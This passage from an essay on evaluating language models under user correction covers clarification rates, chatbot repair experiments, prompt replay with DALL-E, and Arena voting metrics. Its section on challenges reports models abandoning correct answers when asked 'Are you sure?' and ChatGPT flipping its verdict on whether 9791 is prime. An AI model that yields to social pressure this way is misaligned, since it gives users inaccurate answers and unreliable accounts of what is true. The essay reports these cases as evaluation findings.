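The models asked for clarification as rarely as the person playing the assistant did, at 2 percent. Users clarified more with a model (6 percent) than with a person (3 percent), perhaps partly because the models' longer replies gave them more to ask about. Shaikh and colleagues present the threefold gap between users and models as a failure of the models to do their share, but the human assistant clarified no more often than the models. The gap between users and models was larger for follow-ups. Users asked 15.6 times as many as the models, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistant.

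Corrections also come in runs. In WildChat, the chance that a conversation's first turn contained a repair or another sign of trouble was 0.12, and after one such turn the chance of another was 0.30. In Bing Chat, it rose from 0.08 to 0.32. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as compounding failure, but difficult conversations would produce the same pattern even if no failure led to another. For example, if a fifth of conversations were hard, with a 40 percent chance of a correction at every turn, and the rest were easy, with a 5 percent chance, the overall rate would be 12 percent and the rate after a first correction would be 28 percent. Signs of success clustered in the logs too. In WildChat, the chance of one rose from 0.32 to 0.47 after an earlier success, which also suggests that some conversations are easier than others.

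### Predicting trouble from the request

Some corrections can be traced to the user's request. Shaikh and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to predict from the user's message alone what the user would do after the reply. Given one request that led to a correction and one that did not, it would rank the two correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The requests that led to corrections were not all incomplete. One clearly asked for a prediction of a football match, but answering it needed current information that a model may not have.

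The prompts for RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat, were selected with the same predictor. A model scores a point on a request if it asks a clarifying question when the user is likely to run into trouble, asks a follow-up question when the user is likely to build on the answer, or answers without a question in all other cases. Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. They were correct on 96 percent of the requests that called for no question but only 2 percent of the rest. Llama 3.1 8B reached 54 percent when the predictor was used to choose which requests got an added instruction to ask a question.

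RIFTS measures whether a model asks for clarification, not whether the user then gets a better answer. An extra instruction improved scores so much that the low ones seem to reflect default behavior more than ability, and default behavior changes between versions. According to Shaikh's slides, Deep Research always asks for clarification. Anyone evaluating a current model should therefore measure how often it asks instead of assuming 2 percent.

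### Errors that users let pass

People don't query everything that puzzles them. *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents* (Corti and Gillespie, 2016) tested whether people query less when they know the words come from a machine. In ten-minute sessions, 108 adults talked with Cleverbot, a chatbot that draws its replies from past conversations and often produces nonsense. They spoke aloud while a researcher in the next room typed their words into the program. Some participants read its replies on a screen. Others heard them from a woman in the room, who repeated them from a hidden earpiece. In each group, some knew a program was choosing the words and some did not.

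The outcome was how often a participant queried a reply, for example with "What?" or "I don't understand". Corti's thesis, *Developing the cyranoid method*, reports that the odds of a query were 41 percent lower when participants knew about the program and 32 percent lower when they read from a screen. If 20 percent of replies would otherwise have drawn a query, the 41 percent reduction would leave about 13 percent. The transcripts did not reveal the condition to the coders, whose agreement was high (kappa of 0.81). In one transcript, a participant asks what the partner thinks of a strike on the London Underground, gets a sentence about a celestial being with powers of divine intervention, and replies "Fair enough" without querying the answer.

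Participants still cooperated when Cleverbot queried something they had said, trying to explain it 84 percent of the time on average. Neither the screen nor knowing about the program made a detectable difference to this rate, though there were only 210 such queries. Cleverbot properly explained what it had said in response to only 22 percent of the queries it received.

Most of these queries would count as clarifications in the scheme above. In the logs that Shaikh and colleagues studied, users directed more clarifications at models than at a person. The two results are compatible. Cleverbot chose the replies in every condition of the experiment, so the differences came from what people saw and believed. In the logs, the replies differed, and those from models may have given people more to query.

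Fluent wrong answers are harder to spot than Cleverbot's nonsense was. When a user of a current model lets an error pass, she may have decided it didn't matter or may not have noticed it, and the transcript looks the same either way. Abbaschian calls it an undetected misunderstanding when the model misinterprets the user and neither of them detects it. Abbaschian also cites an estimate that people in conversation start a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, so a log with almost no repairs is not good evidence that everything went well. To find the errors that users let pass, someone has to check a sample of the answers that drew no complaint.

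### How models respond to correction

Whether a correction helps depends on what the model does with it. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude*, tested five models on about 5,100 maths word problems, roughly half of which had no answer. In separate runs, they followed every answer with one of three challenges: "Are you sure?", the same question about the specific answer, or "Shouldn't it be 36?", although 36 was never correct. Nobody chose the challenges in response to what the model had said, so this tests unaided ability. The table gives percentages for the solvable problems, with ranges across the three challenges.

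| Model | First answer correct | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97 | 99 to 100 | about 5 to 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 98 | 12 to 24 |
| Phi-4 | 97 | 97 to 100 | about 5 to 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 95 | 57 to 69 | 62 to 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 85 | 63 to 92 | up to 62 |

GPT-4o rarely changed its answer, whether it was right or wrong. The DeepSeek model corrected most of its errors but also changed many correct answers. If a user asked the DeepSeek model "Are you sure?" after every solvable problem, its accuracy would fall from 95 percent to about 57 percent. Some of that fall may come from the scoring, which counted only the final answer in a marked box. A model that reaffirmed its answer without boxing it again would apparently have lost the point. Claude made only about 50 errors on these problems, so its correction rate is based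 on between 6 and 12 answers.

On the unsolvable problems, suggesting a wrong answer did more damage than asking a neutral question. Claude had wrongly given an answer to more than half of these problems. When asked whether it was sure, it withdrew between 34 and 46 percent of those answers. When the challenge included 36 as a suggested answer, it withdrew only 13 percent and moved to a new wrong answer in 39 percent of cases. Current models may respond differently, but these five models varied enough that an evaluator can't assume a user's doubts help.

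An apology doesn't show that a repair succeeded either. Pütz and Esposito asked ChatGPT whether 9791 is a prime number, and it wrongly answered no. When they asked "Are you sure?", it apologised and changed its answer to yes. When they asked again, it apologised and went back to no. A user who knew the answer would have stopped after the first challenge, and the error would have looked fixed in the log after one correction.

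Exchanges between models can also go wrong. In a negotiation game in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, models working alone could identify the best way to divide shared resources, but pairs consistently failed to reach it.

### Measures to report

Suppose users bring a model 100 tasks, and researchers check its answers against an answer key or have an independent expert judge them. The model's first answer is right on 60 tasks. Users correct the model on 30 of the other 40 and give up on 10. Half of the corrections work, which brings the total to 75. Of the 15 tasks where the correction failed, users correct the model again on 10, and it solves 5 of those, for a final total of 80.

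*First-answer success* is 60 percent. Requests that readers judged incomplete belong on a separate line, because otherwise a model gets a zero for sensibly asking a question.

*Success after n corrections* is 75 percent for one correction and 80 percent for two. These figures also depend on users' patience. If no users had given up and half of all corrections had still worked, the same model would have reached 80 and 90 percent. An evaluator should therefore report how many users gave up at each step.

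*Corrections per solved task* is 40 divided by 80, or 0.5. The 40 include corrections on tasks that the model never solved. Excluding those would lower the figure to 25 divided by 80, or about 0.31, and could make a model seem to need less help only because its users' corrections failed. If 24 of the 40 corrections fixed model errors and 16 added details missing from the request, then users compensated for the model 0.3 times per solved task.

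Users corrected 30 of the 40 wrong first answers and let the other 10 pass. Without this correction rate, it is hard to tell a model that makes few mistakes from one whose mistakes users don't challenge.

Even the rise from 60 to 80 percent is not all due to what users wrote. A model that has a 60 percent chance of solving a task on each independent try will solve it within two tries 84 percent of the time, without any new information. Real tries are less independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, so the evaluator has to measure the benefit of repetition. One way is to resend each failed request word for word in a fresh session, as many times as the user corrected the model, and count how many tasks it then solves.

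## Replaying prompts to separate model gains from user gains

*Replay* means running prompts written for one model on another. This shows how much the change of model helps when the user's wording stays the same. Resending a prompt to the same model shows how much another try helps.

Evaluators need replay because people may write differently once they have a better model. Suppose a company's staff solve 60 percent of their tasks with an old model and 75 percent with its successor. Some of the 15-point gain may come from fuller requests, which the staff began to write when they noticed the new model could follow them. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) used replay to measure that part of the gain in two experiments with almost 37,000 prompts.

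### The model effect and the prompting effect

Call the prompts people write for the old model "old prompts" and those they write for the new one "new prompts". Let Q(model, prompts) stand for the average quality of the results. An upgrade takes quality from Q(old model, old prompts) to Q(new model, new prompts), and the gain splits into two parts:

model effect = Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)

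prompting effect = Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)

In ordinary use nobody sees Q(new model, old prompts), because people with the new model write new prompts. Replay supplies it.

Jahani and colleagues also offer a small theory of why people change their prompts. Their quality function is

Q(θ, s, x) = 1 − e^(−θsx)

where θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill at prompting and x is the effort the user puts into the prompt. Quality rises with all three and levels off at 1, a perfect result. Each unit of effort costs the user k, so a sensible user picks the x that makes Q − kx as large as possible:

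x* = ln(θs / k) / (θs)

Suppose a user has skill 0.5, her model improves from capacity 0.4 to 0.8, and each unit of effort subtracts 0.15 from her payoff. Her optimal effort rises from 1.4 to 2.5, and quality rises from 0.25 to 0.625. Her old effort on the new model would have given a quality of 0.4375, so the model effect and the prompting effect are 0.1875 each.

If she counts each unit of effort as a loss of only 0.05 in quality, her best effort falls from 6.9 to 5.2. Quality still rises from 0.75 to 0.875, but it would have reached 0.9375 if she had put her old effort into the new model. The model effect is again 0.1875, and the prompting effect is −0.0625 because she puts in less effort with the better model.

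Jahani and colleagues assume that prompting is almost no burden to users, which creates a problem for their theory. In the longer preprint of their paper, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) derive a formula in which the prompting effect of a small upgrade turns negative once θs exceeds about 2.7 times k. Under their assumption, this formula implies that people should put less effort into prompts for a better model, but their participants wrote longer ones. A second formula in the appendix, which sets no ceiling on quality, does predict more effort for a better model. The researchers call both formulas illustrative, and the split into two effects does not depend on either.

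### Copying a picture

Both experiments used DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, two old OpenAI image generators. In December 2023, Jahani and colleagues recruited people online and randomly assigned them to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 or DALL-E 3 with automatic prompt rewriting. Participants didn't know which system they had. Each person saw one of 15 target pictures and had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts to reproduce it. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was in the top fifth. The generators kept no memory of earlier prompts, as participants knew, so each prompt had to make sense alone.

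The analysis covers the first ten prompts from each of 1,893 people. Jahani and colleagues generated ten images from every prompt and used a neural network called CLIP to turn each image into a list of numbers. They scored each image by how closely its list matched the target image's, with 1 for a perfect match, then averaged the ten scores to reduce the effect of random variation between images.

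People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, a modest gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24 percent longer, and the difference grew over successive attempts. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the words in both groups, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding.

The researchers then ran both groups' prompts on both models. The table shows the average similarity relative to DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 2.

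| Prompts written for | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

The model effect is 0.0084, or 51 percent of the gain. Jahani and colleagues put the prompting effect at 0.0079, or 48 percent. (They estimated each figure separately, so the parts do not add up exactly.)

The estimate that prompts account for about half of the gain is rough. The published p-value of 0.024 implies a 95 percent interval for the prompting effect of about 0.001 to 0.015, or 6 to 90 percent of the gain. The choice of measure affects the estimate less. The prompts' share was 45 percent with a different similarity score and 56 percent when the researchers standardised scores within each picture and attempt.

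Anyone repeating the design should report the prompting effect on first prompts separately, which would make the estimate more convincing. Participants write their first prompt before seeing any of their model's output, so the prompting effect there should be zero apart from chance. In the appendix, Jahani and colleagues fit a straight line to the scores, which puts the DALL-E 3 group ahead by about 0.013 at the first attempt, more than the average model effect of 0.0084. First prompts may have gained more from the better model than later ones did, or the DALL-E 3 group may have happened to contain better describers, in which case part of the measured prompting effect is due to chance. The figures are too imprecise to tell which explanation is right.

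The prompting effect also leaves out most of the help that users give, because it counts only how much more the new model's users contributed than the old model's users did. On the same fitted line, people with DALL-E 2 improved by about 0.0011 per attempt, or roughly 0.010 between the first prompt and the tenth. That improvement is larger than the whole model effect, but it is part of the baseline. To measure how much users helped in total, an evaluator has to compare their later prompts with their first ones on the same model.

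### Designing a logo

The second experiment ran in the summer of 2025 with 1,857 people and the same three systems. Each participant got a short brief instead of a target picture. One brief asked for a logo for a family brewery in Vermont that had to show a pine tree, hops and barley. A small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, compared about 21 million pairs of logos. The researchers turned these comparisons into Bradley–Terry scores, in which the difference between two logos' scores gives the chance that one beats the other.

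DALL-E 3 raised the score by 0.81, which means an average logo made with it would beat an average DALL-E 2 logo about 69 percent of the time. The model effect accounted for 0.748 of that gain, or 93 percent. The prompting effect accounted for the other 0.058, or 7 percent, and could easily have been zero.

People with DALL-E 3 again wrote longer prompts, by 25 percent. Prompts lengthened by almost the same amount in both experiments, but changes in how people prompted accounted for half of the gain in one and almost none in the other. Prompt length is therefore a poor measure of how much people help, just as convergence was.

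Jahani and colleagues explain the contrast by the type of task, arguing that precise instructions help more when there is a fixed target than when many different results would be good. This is plausible, but they did not assign people at random to the two tasks, and the tasks also differed in other ways. They were run eighteen months apart, and in that time the share of participants who had never used GPT dropped from about 31 percent to 10 percent. Human raters also disagreed so much about the logos that the researchers relied on the language model's ratings, which would hide the benefit of a detailed prompt if the model overlooked details. The logo brief may also have mattered, because it already stated in words what the logo should contain, while people copying a picture had to find the words themselves.

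### The other order

The split so far changes the model first and the prompts second. It is just as legitimate to change the prompts first, which means measuring the prompting effect on the old model:

prompting effect = Q(old model, new prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)

model effect = Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(old model, new prompts)

On DALL-E 2, the prompts written for DALL-E 3 scored 0.0020 higher than DALL-E 2 users' own prompts in the copying task and 0.0125 lower in the logo task, but neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The order changes the split as follows.

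| Task | Prompting effect measured on | Model effect | Prompting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 (51%) | 0.0079 (48%) |
| Copying | DALL-E 2 | 0.0144 (88%) | 0.0020 (12%) |
| Logos | DALL-E 3 | 0.748 (93%) | 0.058 (7%) |
| Logos | DALL-E 2 | 0.820 (102%) | −0.013 (−2%) |

For copying, the users' share drops from about half to about an eighth, even though the data are the same. It isn't clear whether the share is even positive, because the newer prompts did slightly worse on DALL-E 2 when the researchers standardised the scores.

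The two orders give splits that differ by roughly 0.006 of similarity, more than a third of the gain. This part appears only when a detailed prompt runs on a model that can use the detail, so it comes from the combination of prompt and model. The newer prompts gained 0.0144 from the better model, while the older ones gained 0.0084. That difference is probably not due to chance, because each prompt ran on both models, which cancels out differences between the writers.

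The quality function does not reproduce this pattern. Its formula lets any model benefit from more effort, so in the example with costly effort, the user's new effort would have raised the old model's quality from 0.25 to 0.39, whereas DALL-E 2 showed no clear benefit.

Some analysts would average the two orders, which gives the Shapley value from game theory. For copying, that assigns 30 percent to the prompts and 70 percent to the model. But averaging splits the joint part equally by convention, and the experiment doesn't show that the contributions were equal. Publishing the results for all four combinations is more useful because readers can then calculate either split.

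### Credit for better prompts

Assignment was random and blind, so apart from chance, the DALL-E 3 group wrote different prompts only because they had a different model. The whole 0.0164 advantage is therefore an effect of giving people DALL-E 3, including the half that the copying result links to their prompts. Jahani and colleagues compare their split to mediation analysis, which separates a cause's direct effect from its indirect effect through something else, in this case what the user writes.

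The right figure depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know what new users will achieve with DALL-E 3 should use 0.0164. A company whose software uses a fixed prompt should expect something closer to 0.0084, which is also the better figure for a claim about capability on the same inputs.

In a Columbia Business School article, the co-author David Holtz concludes that people must keep updating how they work with models, and the article recommends recurring investment in the workers who use them. The experiment only partly supports that investment, because participants adapted by trial and error in less than half an hour, with no training in prompting. They needed a chance to see results and try again, which they would not have had with a fixed template.

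A model should get only limited credit for its users' prompts. Users may write a better second message because the model asked a good question, which deserves some credit, or because it failed in an obvious way, as with the wrong price for the jacket. Random assignment would count both improvements as effects of the model. An evaluator should therefore report how many words or minutes the user spent to get the gain, alongside the gain.

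### Hidden rewriting and changes in the service

In the third group, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before DALL-E 3 received it, without the participant's knowledge. In the copying task, this removed 58 percent of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2, leaving a gain of 0.0069. GPT-4 could not see the target picture and often added details unrelated to it. In the logo task, rewriting made no detectable difference. Scores were 3.2 percent higher than without it, with an interval from −5.6 to 12.1 percent.

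Rewriting also affected the main comparison. OpenAI's service offered no way to turn it off, so the researchers added a hidden instruction telling GPT-4 to use the prompt as it stood. GPT-4 still altered 59 percent of the prompts in that group, though more lightly. The apparent effect of a better image generator is therefore partly an effect of GPT-4's rewriting. Anyone running a replay should save both the text the user typed and the text that finally reached the model.

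A service can change between the original session and the replay. The copying replays ran three to six months after the experiment, so the researchers generated new images for all four combinations of prompts and models. If they had compared the new images with the original ones, an update to either model could have been mistaken for an effect of the prompts. OpenAI had also changed its content filters, and some prompts that had once worked no longer produced enough images, so the researchers dropped them.

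### Evidence from language models

There seems to be no published repeat of the full design with current language models. The existing evidence covers only parts of it.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes moving a prompt tuned for Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The old prompt worked well on the new model, and neither manual nor automatic adaptation produced a clearly better one. Some automatically adapted prompts reduced errors on the basic test set, largely by making the model answer "I don't know" more often, but they lowered accuracy on a second set of questions. The prompting effect seems close to zero here, though only for revisions made by developers and software. A user reacting to a bad answer may find improvements that they miss.

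*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) compares six models on the fixed prompts of HELM, a standard collection of benchmarks, and on the best of several more structured prompts. The better prompts raised average accuracy by 6 percent. They helped o3-mini, a reasoning model, less than they helped the others, so its lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet shrank. As with DALL-E, the measured difference between two models depends on which prompts the evaluator holds fixed. But better prompts don't always favour the stronger model. DALL-E 3 made better use of detailed prompts than the weaker DALL-E 2, while among the language models the smaller open ones gained most from structured prompts.

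Users of language models change their wording after an upgrade. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studied the opening messages of about 140,000 WildChat sessions. People settled on a few ways of phrasing requests within a handful of sessions, and began to vary them again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The study did not replay the prompts, so it can't show whether the new phrasing worked any better. People also chose when to switch models.

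A test that replays prompts from old logs may underrate a newer model that needs different instructions. The people who wrote those prompts had learned what worked with the earlier model, and prompts can drift towards what suits one model.

### Replaying a conversation

Replay was simple in the image experiments because every prompt had to stand alone. Some participants forgot this. One typed "on the last post make the book open", which the generator couldn't use because it had no memory of its last picture. Scores fell at the second attempt in both tasks, and in the copying task the researchers found many second prompts that referred to the first. People write this way all the time in a chat, where the model can see the earlier messages.

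The user who dropped a violin on a bottle had to explain that the bottle broke, not the violin. If a new model understands this at once, the recorded correction addresses a mistake that model never made. Replaying the correction could confuse the new model, and would not show what the user would have said next.

An evaluator can avoid the mismatch by leaving the old model's replies in the transcript and asking the new model only for the next reply. The conversation then makes sense, but it contains all the help the user gave the old model. If the replay of the jacket conversation begins after the hint about four fifths, the new model's success does not show whether it needed the hint.

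People may also ask a better model for different things. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which everyone first asks for a routine email. Users who get an excellent draft next ask for a difficult one, and users who get a merely usable draft ask for another routine email. Both models produce a usable routine email 90 percent of the time. On difficult emails, the old model succeeds 30 percent of the time and the new one 70 percent. Because the new model writes more excellent drafts, eight ninths of its second requests are difficult, compared with one ninth for the old model.

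The new model does at least as well as the old one on both kinds of email, but it succeeds on only 72.2 percent of its second requests, compared with 83.3 percent for the old one. If the old model's second requests were replayed on the new model, it would succeed on 87.8 percent of them, 4.4 points more than the old model. The new model's own second requests are a harder mix, which lowers its success rate by 15.6 points. Li calls these differences the performance effect and the composition effect, and the arithmetic is the same as in the split by Jahani and colleagues.

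The order matters even more here. The old model would succeed on only 36.7 percent of the harder requests that people give the new model. The new model's advantage is 35.6 percentage points on those requests, compared with 4.4 on the old model's requests. An old model's log contains few of the tasks that people had learned not to give it, so replaying the log can miss most of an improvement.

In the copying experiment, the target never changed, so the prompting effect came from how users described it. In live use, the prompting effect combines a help effect from better wording with a selection effect from a different choice of tasks. To measure only the help effect, an evaluator has to give both groups of users the same tasks.

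Li notes that AI developers already replay conversations from deployed models on candidate models to forecast how they will perform. One use is safety testing, where the forecast could fail if users of the new model turn out to make riskier requests. For success rates, Li gives a condition under which replay and a live test are sure to favour the same model:

gain in replay ≥ (share of requests that change type) × (new model's highest success rate − its lowest)

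If replay shows a gain of 10 points, and the new model's success rates on different types of request range from 50 to 90 percent, the ranking is safe as long as no more than a quarter of requests change type. In the email example, seven ninths of the requests change type and the rates differ by 20 points, so the gain would have to be at least 15.6 points, and it is only 4.4. The share of requests that change type has to be estimated from earlier upgrades, because users have not yet used the new model. The types also have to be narrow, since putting all the emails under "writing" would hide the whole shift.

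### Workarounds for chat

The simplest solution is to replay only first turns. An opening message doesn't respond to anything the old model said in that conversation, so it tests both models fairly. Zhu and colleagues also chose opening messages, because later messages depend too much on context. This method measures how often each model's first answer succeeds on the same requests, but not how well the model handles corrections. Only the opening message of a person's first session is free of the old model's influence, since the person may bring habits learned from that model to later sessions.

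An evaluator who needs later turns can *replay up to a branching point*. The new model answers the opening message, and a coder decides whether the user would still have sent their next recorded message. If so, the replay continues with that message; otherwise, the conversation has branched and the replay stops. The violin conversation would branch as soon as the new model gave advice about the bottle, because the user would no longer need to send the correction.

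Suppose 30 percent of the remaining conversations branch after each reply. Of 100 conversations, 70 reach the second message and 49 reach the third. The two models behaved most alike in those 49, so comparing only the final answers there would miss the differences that made the other 51 branch. The evaluator should score each branched conversation at the reply where it branched and report results for all 100.

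The old model also needs to be rerun on the logged prompts, because its replies vary from one run to the next. If the old model's rerun branches from its own log after the first reply in 20 of 100 conversations, and the new model branches in 30, only the extra 10 are evidence that the models differ.

To find out what happens after the branch, the evaluator has to recruit new users to continue the conversation from there. Each participant first reads the conversation so far and a note describing what the original user wanted and any facts that user knew. The note must not contain the answer. The evaluator should randomly assign participants to the old or new model, with each model giving its own reply at the branching point. Comparing new users of the new model with the original users of the old one would confuse a change of model with a change of people. Even with random assignment, participants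 will differ in skill, so the evaluator needs enough of them and a statistical model of user skill.

Fresh users show joint performance from the branching point onwards, but the evaluator can't swap their messages between models because they respond to different replies. The evaluator can instead ask each participant, at the end, to put the whole request into a single message that someone who hadn't seen the conversation would understand. Running those messages on both models restores the four combinations of the image experiments. Writing the summary may improve the request, so participants in both model groups have to do it. Coders should also remove any message that gives away the answer, because a shopper who has already learned that the jacket cost €100 may include that in the summary.

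## Checking ratings, votes and preference data for user help

Many comparisons between models rely on people's opinions instead of checked results. People pick the better of two replies or score a conversation out of five, and developers use those judgments to rank models or train new ones. Users' help affects a ranking differently from a success rate. If every model gets the same help, the ranking stays the same, but the gaps between good and bad models shrink.

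### How votes become ratings

The best-known voting site is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which also produced the logo scores in the DALL-E experiment. Each model has a rating R, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

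P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time, and a model that is 100 points ahead wins 64 percent of the time. The software finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. Adding 50 points to every rating would not change the predicted win rates, so the overall level is arbitrary. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* sets the level in its score charts by holding one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114.

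Suppose a strong model's first answer is right 80 percent of the time and a weak model's 60 percent, independently of each other. Voters pick the right answer when only one is right, and otherwise split evenly. Only the strong model is right in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32 percent of battles. Both models are right in 48 percent and both are wrong in 8 percent, and the strong model gets half of those votes, or 28 percent of the total. Its share is therefore 32 + 28 = 60 percent, which gives it a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.60/0.40), or about 70 points.

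Now suppose that whenever at least one answer is wrong, the user sends both models a follow-up before voting. If the follow-up fixes three quarters of each model's failures, the strong model ends up right 95 percent of the time and the other 90 percent. The strong model then gets 52.5 percent of the votes and leads by 17 rating points. Both models look better when judged by their final answers, but the rating gap between them has shrunk by three quarters. Telling them apart with the usual 95 percent confidence would take about 100 votes without the follow-ups and about 1,500 with them.

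The result depends heavily on what the follow-up does, as two variations show.

| Follow-up | Strong model right | Weak model right | Strong model's votes | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 60% | 70 |
| Fixes three quarters of each model's failures | 95% | 90% | 52.5% | 17 |
| The same, but also spoils one correct answer in ten | 92% | 89% | 51.5% | 10 |
| Fixes 90% of the strong model's failures and 25% of the weak one's | 98% | 70% | 64% | 100 |

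In the third row, the user's mistakes hurt the strong model's results. It is more often right when the user objects, so it has more chances to abandon a correct answer. In the last row, help widens the gap between the models because the strong model makes better use of it, as DALL-E 3 did with detailed prompts. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a leaderboard understates the differences between models.

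Voters may also remember which model needed help. If both final answers are right but only one model was right at first, a voter may well prefer that model. If every voter did this, the gap in the second row would return to 70 points.

### Arena's rules

Whether any of this happens on a real site depends on who writes the requests, who receives the follow-ups, when people vote, and whether the voters wrote the conversations themselves.

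Arena's *How It Works* explains that visitors write their own requests. They don't know which models will answer, so they can't save easy tasks for a favourite. But they can still avoid tasks they expect every chatbot to fail, which would raise all the models' success rates and might hide differences on hard tasks.

One kind of vote is less clean because the models being compared inherit a conversation that the visitor shaped around an earlier model's replies. Since March 2026, the site has turned 10 percent of its direct chats, in which the visitor talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that these votes began to count in May. Arena found that a model had an advantage when the earlier replies came from a model by the same company, and that visitors favoured the reply on the left. It added a term for each bias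 to the Bradley–Terry formula to remove the average advantage from the ratings. These terms don't remove the effect of a user's hint, which varies from one conversation to the next.

In Arena's battle mode, the visitor's follow-up messages go to both models. *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, explains that the same two models keep answering until the visitor votes, after which the site draws new ones. This is fairer than letting the visitor coach one model, but a message can still suit one reply better than the other. If one model had correctly answered €100 for the jacket and the other €96, the shopper's hint about four fifths would reach both but help only the second.

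Visitors choose when to vote, so the leaderboard mixes votes on first answers with votes on corrected ones. LMArena's figures from April to July 2025 give a rough idea of the mixture. About 70 percent of votes were the first in their session, and about 18 percent of the conversations that led to a first vote had more than one turn. Together, these figures suggest that 58 percent of votes followed a single exchange, before the user could correct the answer. If every other vote had come after help of the kind in the second row of the table, the constructed gap would be 48 points instead of 70. The real reduction in the gap should be smaller, because many follow-ups ask for something new without correcting anything.

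After the first vote, a conversation's history also affects the ranking. Under the rules LMArena described in 2025, the site gave both new models the previous winning reply as part of their conversation. After a tie, each received one of the two replies. A weak model could then start from a strong model's work. Including these later votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results fell less from the first vote to the second when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. This comparison can't show how much of the effect came from users' corrections, because the earlier replies changed as well.

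The voter is normally the person who wrote the conversation. That person knows best what the request meant, but also has a stake in it and may read the replies charitably. Arena's video leaderboards once let readers compare authors' votes with the overall results, because people other than the author could vote in a public Discord channel and the site published authors' votes as a separate category. In March 2026, Arena limited voting to authors and dropped the category. The change makes the votes more consistent, but new votes can't show whether authors are more lenient than onlookers.

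Arena hides the models' names until after the vote and doesn't count votes cast once the names are visible. This protects against brand loyalty, but voters can still excuse an odd answer, whichever model produced it.

### Approval after corrections

Arena's leaderboard for agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser and a command line, tests one model per session instead of comparing pairs. Arena picks the model at random, hides which one it is, and compares the outcomes with those of an average model. One outcome is whether the user finally approved the task. Others are based on the user's later messages, such as whether praise outnumbers complaints. Arena collected 160,480 tasks in one week of 2026.

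Random assignment removes most of the selection effect, because users can't match their tasks to the model. It doesn't remove the help effect, because users approve the result whether the task worked at once or after five corrections.

Until recently, one of the measures even favoured models that needed correcting. This measure, "steerability", was the share of users' corrections that led to an accepted fix. Suppose one model makes mistakes on 10 of 100 tasks and fixes 6 of them when corrected, while another makes 40 mistakes and fixes 32. The old measure would give the first model 60 percent and the second 80 percent, although the first finished more tasks (96 against 92) and needed a quarter as many corrections.

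On 30 September 2026, Arena changed the score for this reason. Arena now judges every reply it can, so a correct first attempt counts, and repeated corrections weigh more heavily than a single one. Two weeks later it found the same flaw in its measure of command-line errors, which had covered only sessions where something went wrong and so gave no credit to models that made no errors. Anyone quoting a steerability score should check its date and definition, because Arena's help page of November 2026 still gives the older description.

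Final approval remains a separate measure, on which the two models in the example would be only 4 points apart. Arena does calculate the cost of each session, and notes that some models cost more than their listed prices suggest because users need more turns to get what they want. It would be useful to publish the number of turns users take to reach approval alongside final approval, since it shows some of their effort.

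### Ratings that rise without better results

The best evidence of leniency comes from experiments that keep the machine's performance fixed. In 1999, Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney reported that people rated a computer more favourably when they gave the rating on that same computer than when they gave it on another computer or on paper. They interpreted this as politeness. Their programs were far simpler than today's chatbots, so the effect may not be the same size for chatbots, but collecting ratings outside the chat window is an easy precaution.

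A newer experiment, *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025), varied only how a voice agent sounded. People in Ireland played an online game with the agent, in which they took turns naming objects on a grid and picking out objects that the agent named. All the agent's lines were recordings. It spoke fluently for 30 people and began its descriptions with "uh" or "um" for 26. Participants filled in a questionnaire about the agent's competence and dependability before and after the game.

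The two groups gave similar ratings beforehand. Afterwards, the fluent agent's rating was lower, while the hesitant agent's had barely changed. Neither agent could respond to help, and participants never learned whether their own choices were right, so better performance by the hesitant agent can't explain the difference. Jacka and colleagues suggest that hesitation seemed to suit a game in which each side could see things the other couldn't.

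It is safer to conclude that hesitation, a superficial cue, kept one agent's ratings from dropping than that hesitation makes a machine seem cleverer. Participants may have excused the hesitant agent, or they may have judged the fluent one harshly because it sounded more capable than it proved to be. The experiment used one short game and no interviews, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, an evaluator comparing voice systems should give them the same voice and the same hesitations.

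Other studies let performance vary and compare it with ratings. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) introduced HALIE, a framework that collects users' own ratings as well as measurements by outsiders. The researchers recorded 1,015 sessions in which people used one of four language models for tasks such as crosswords, quizzes and summaries.

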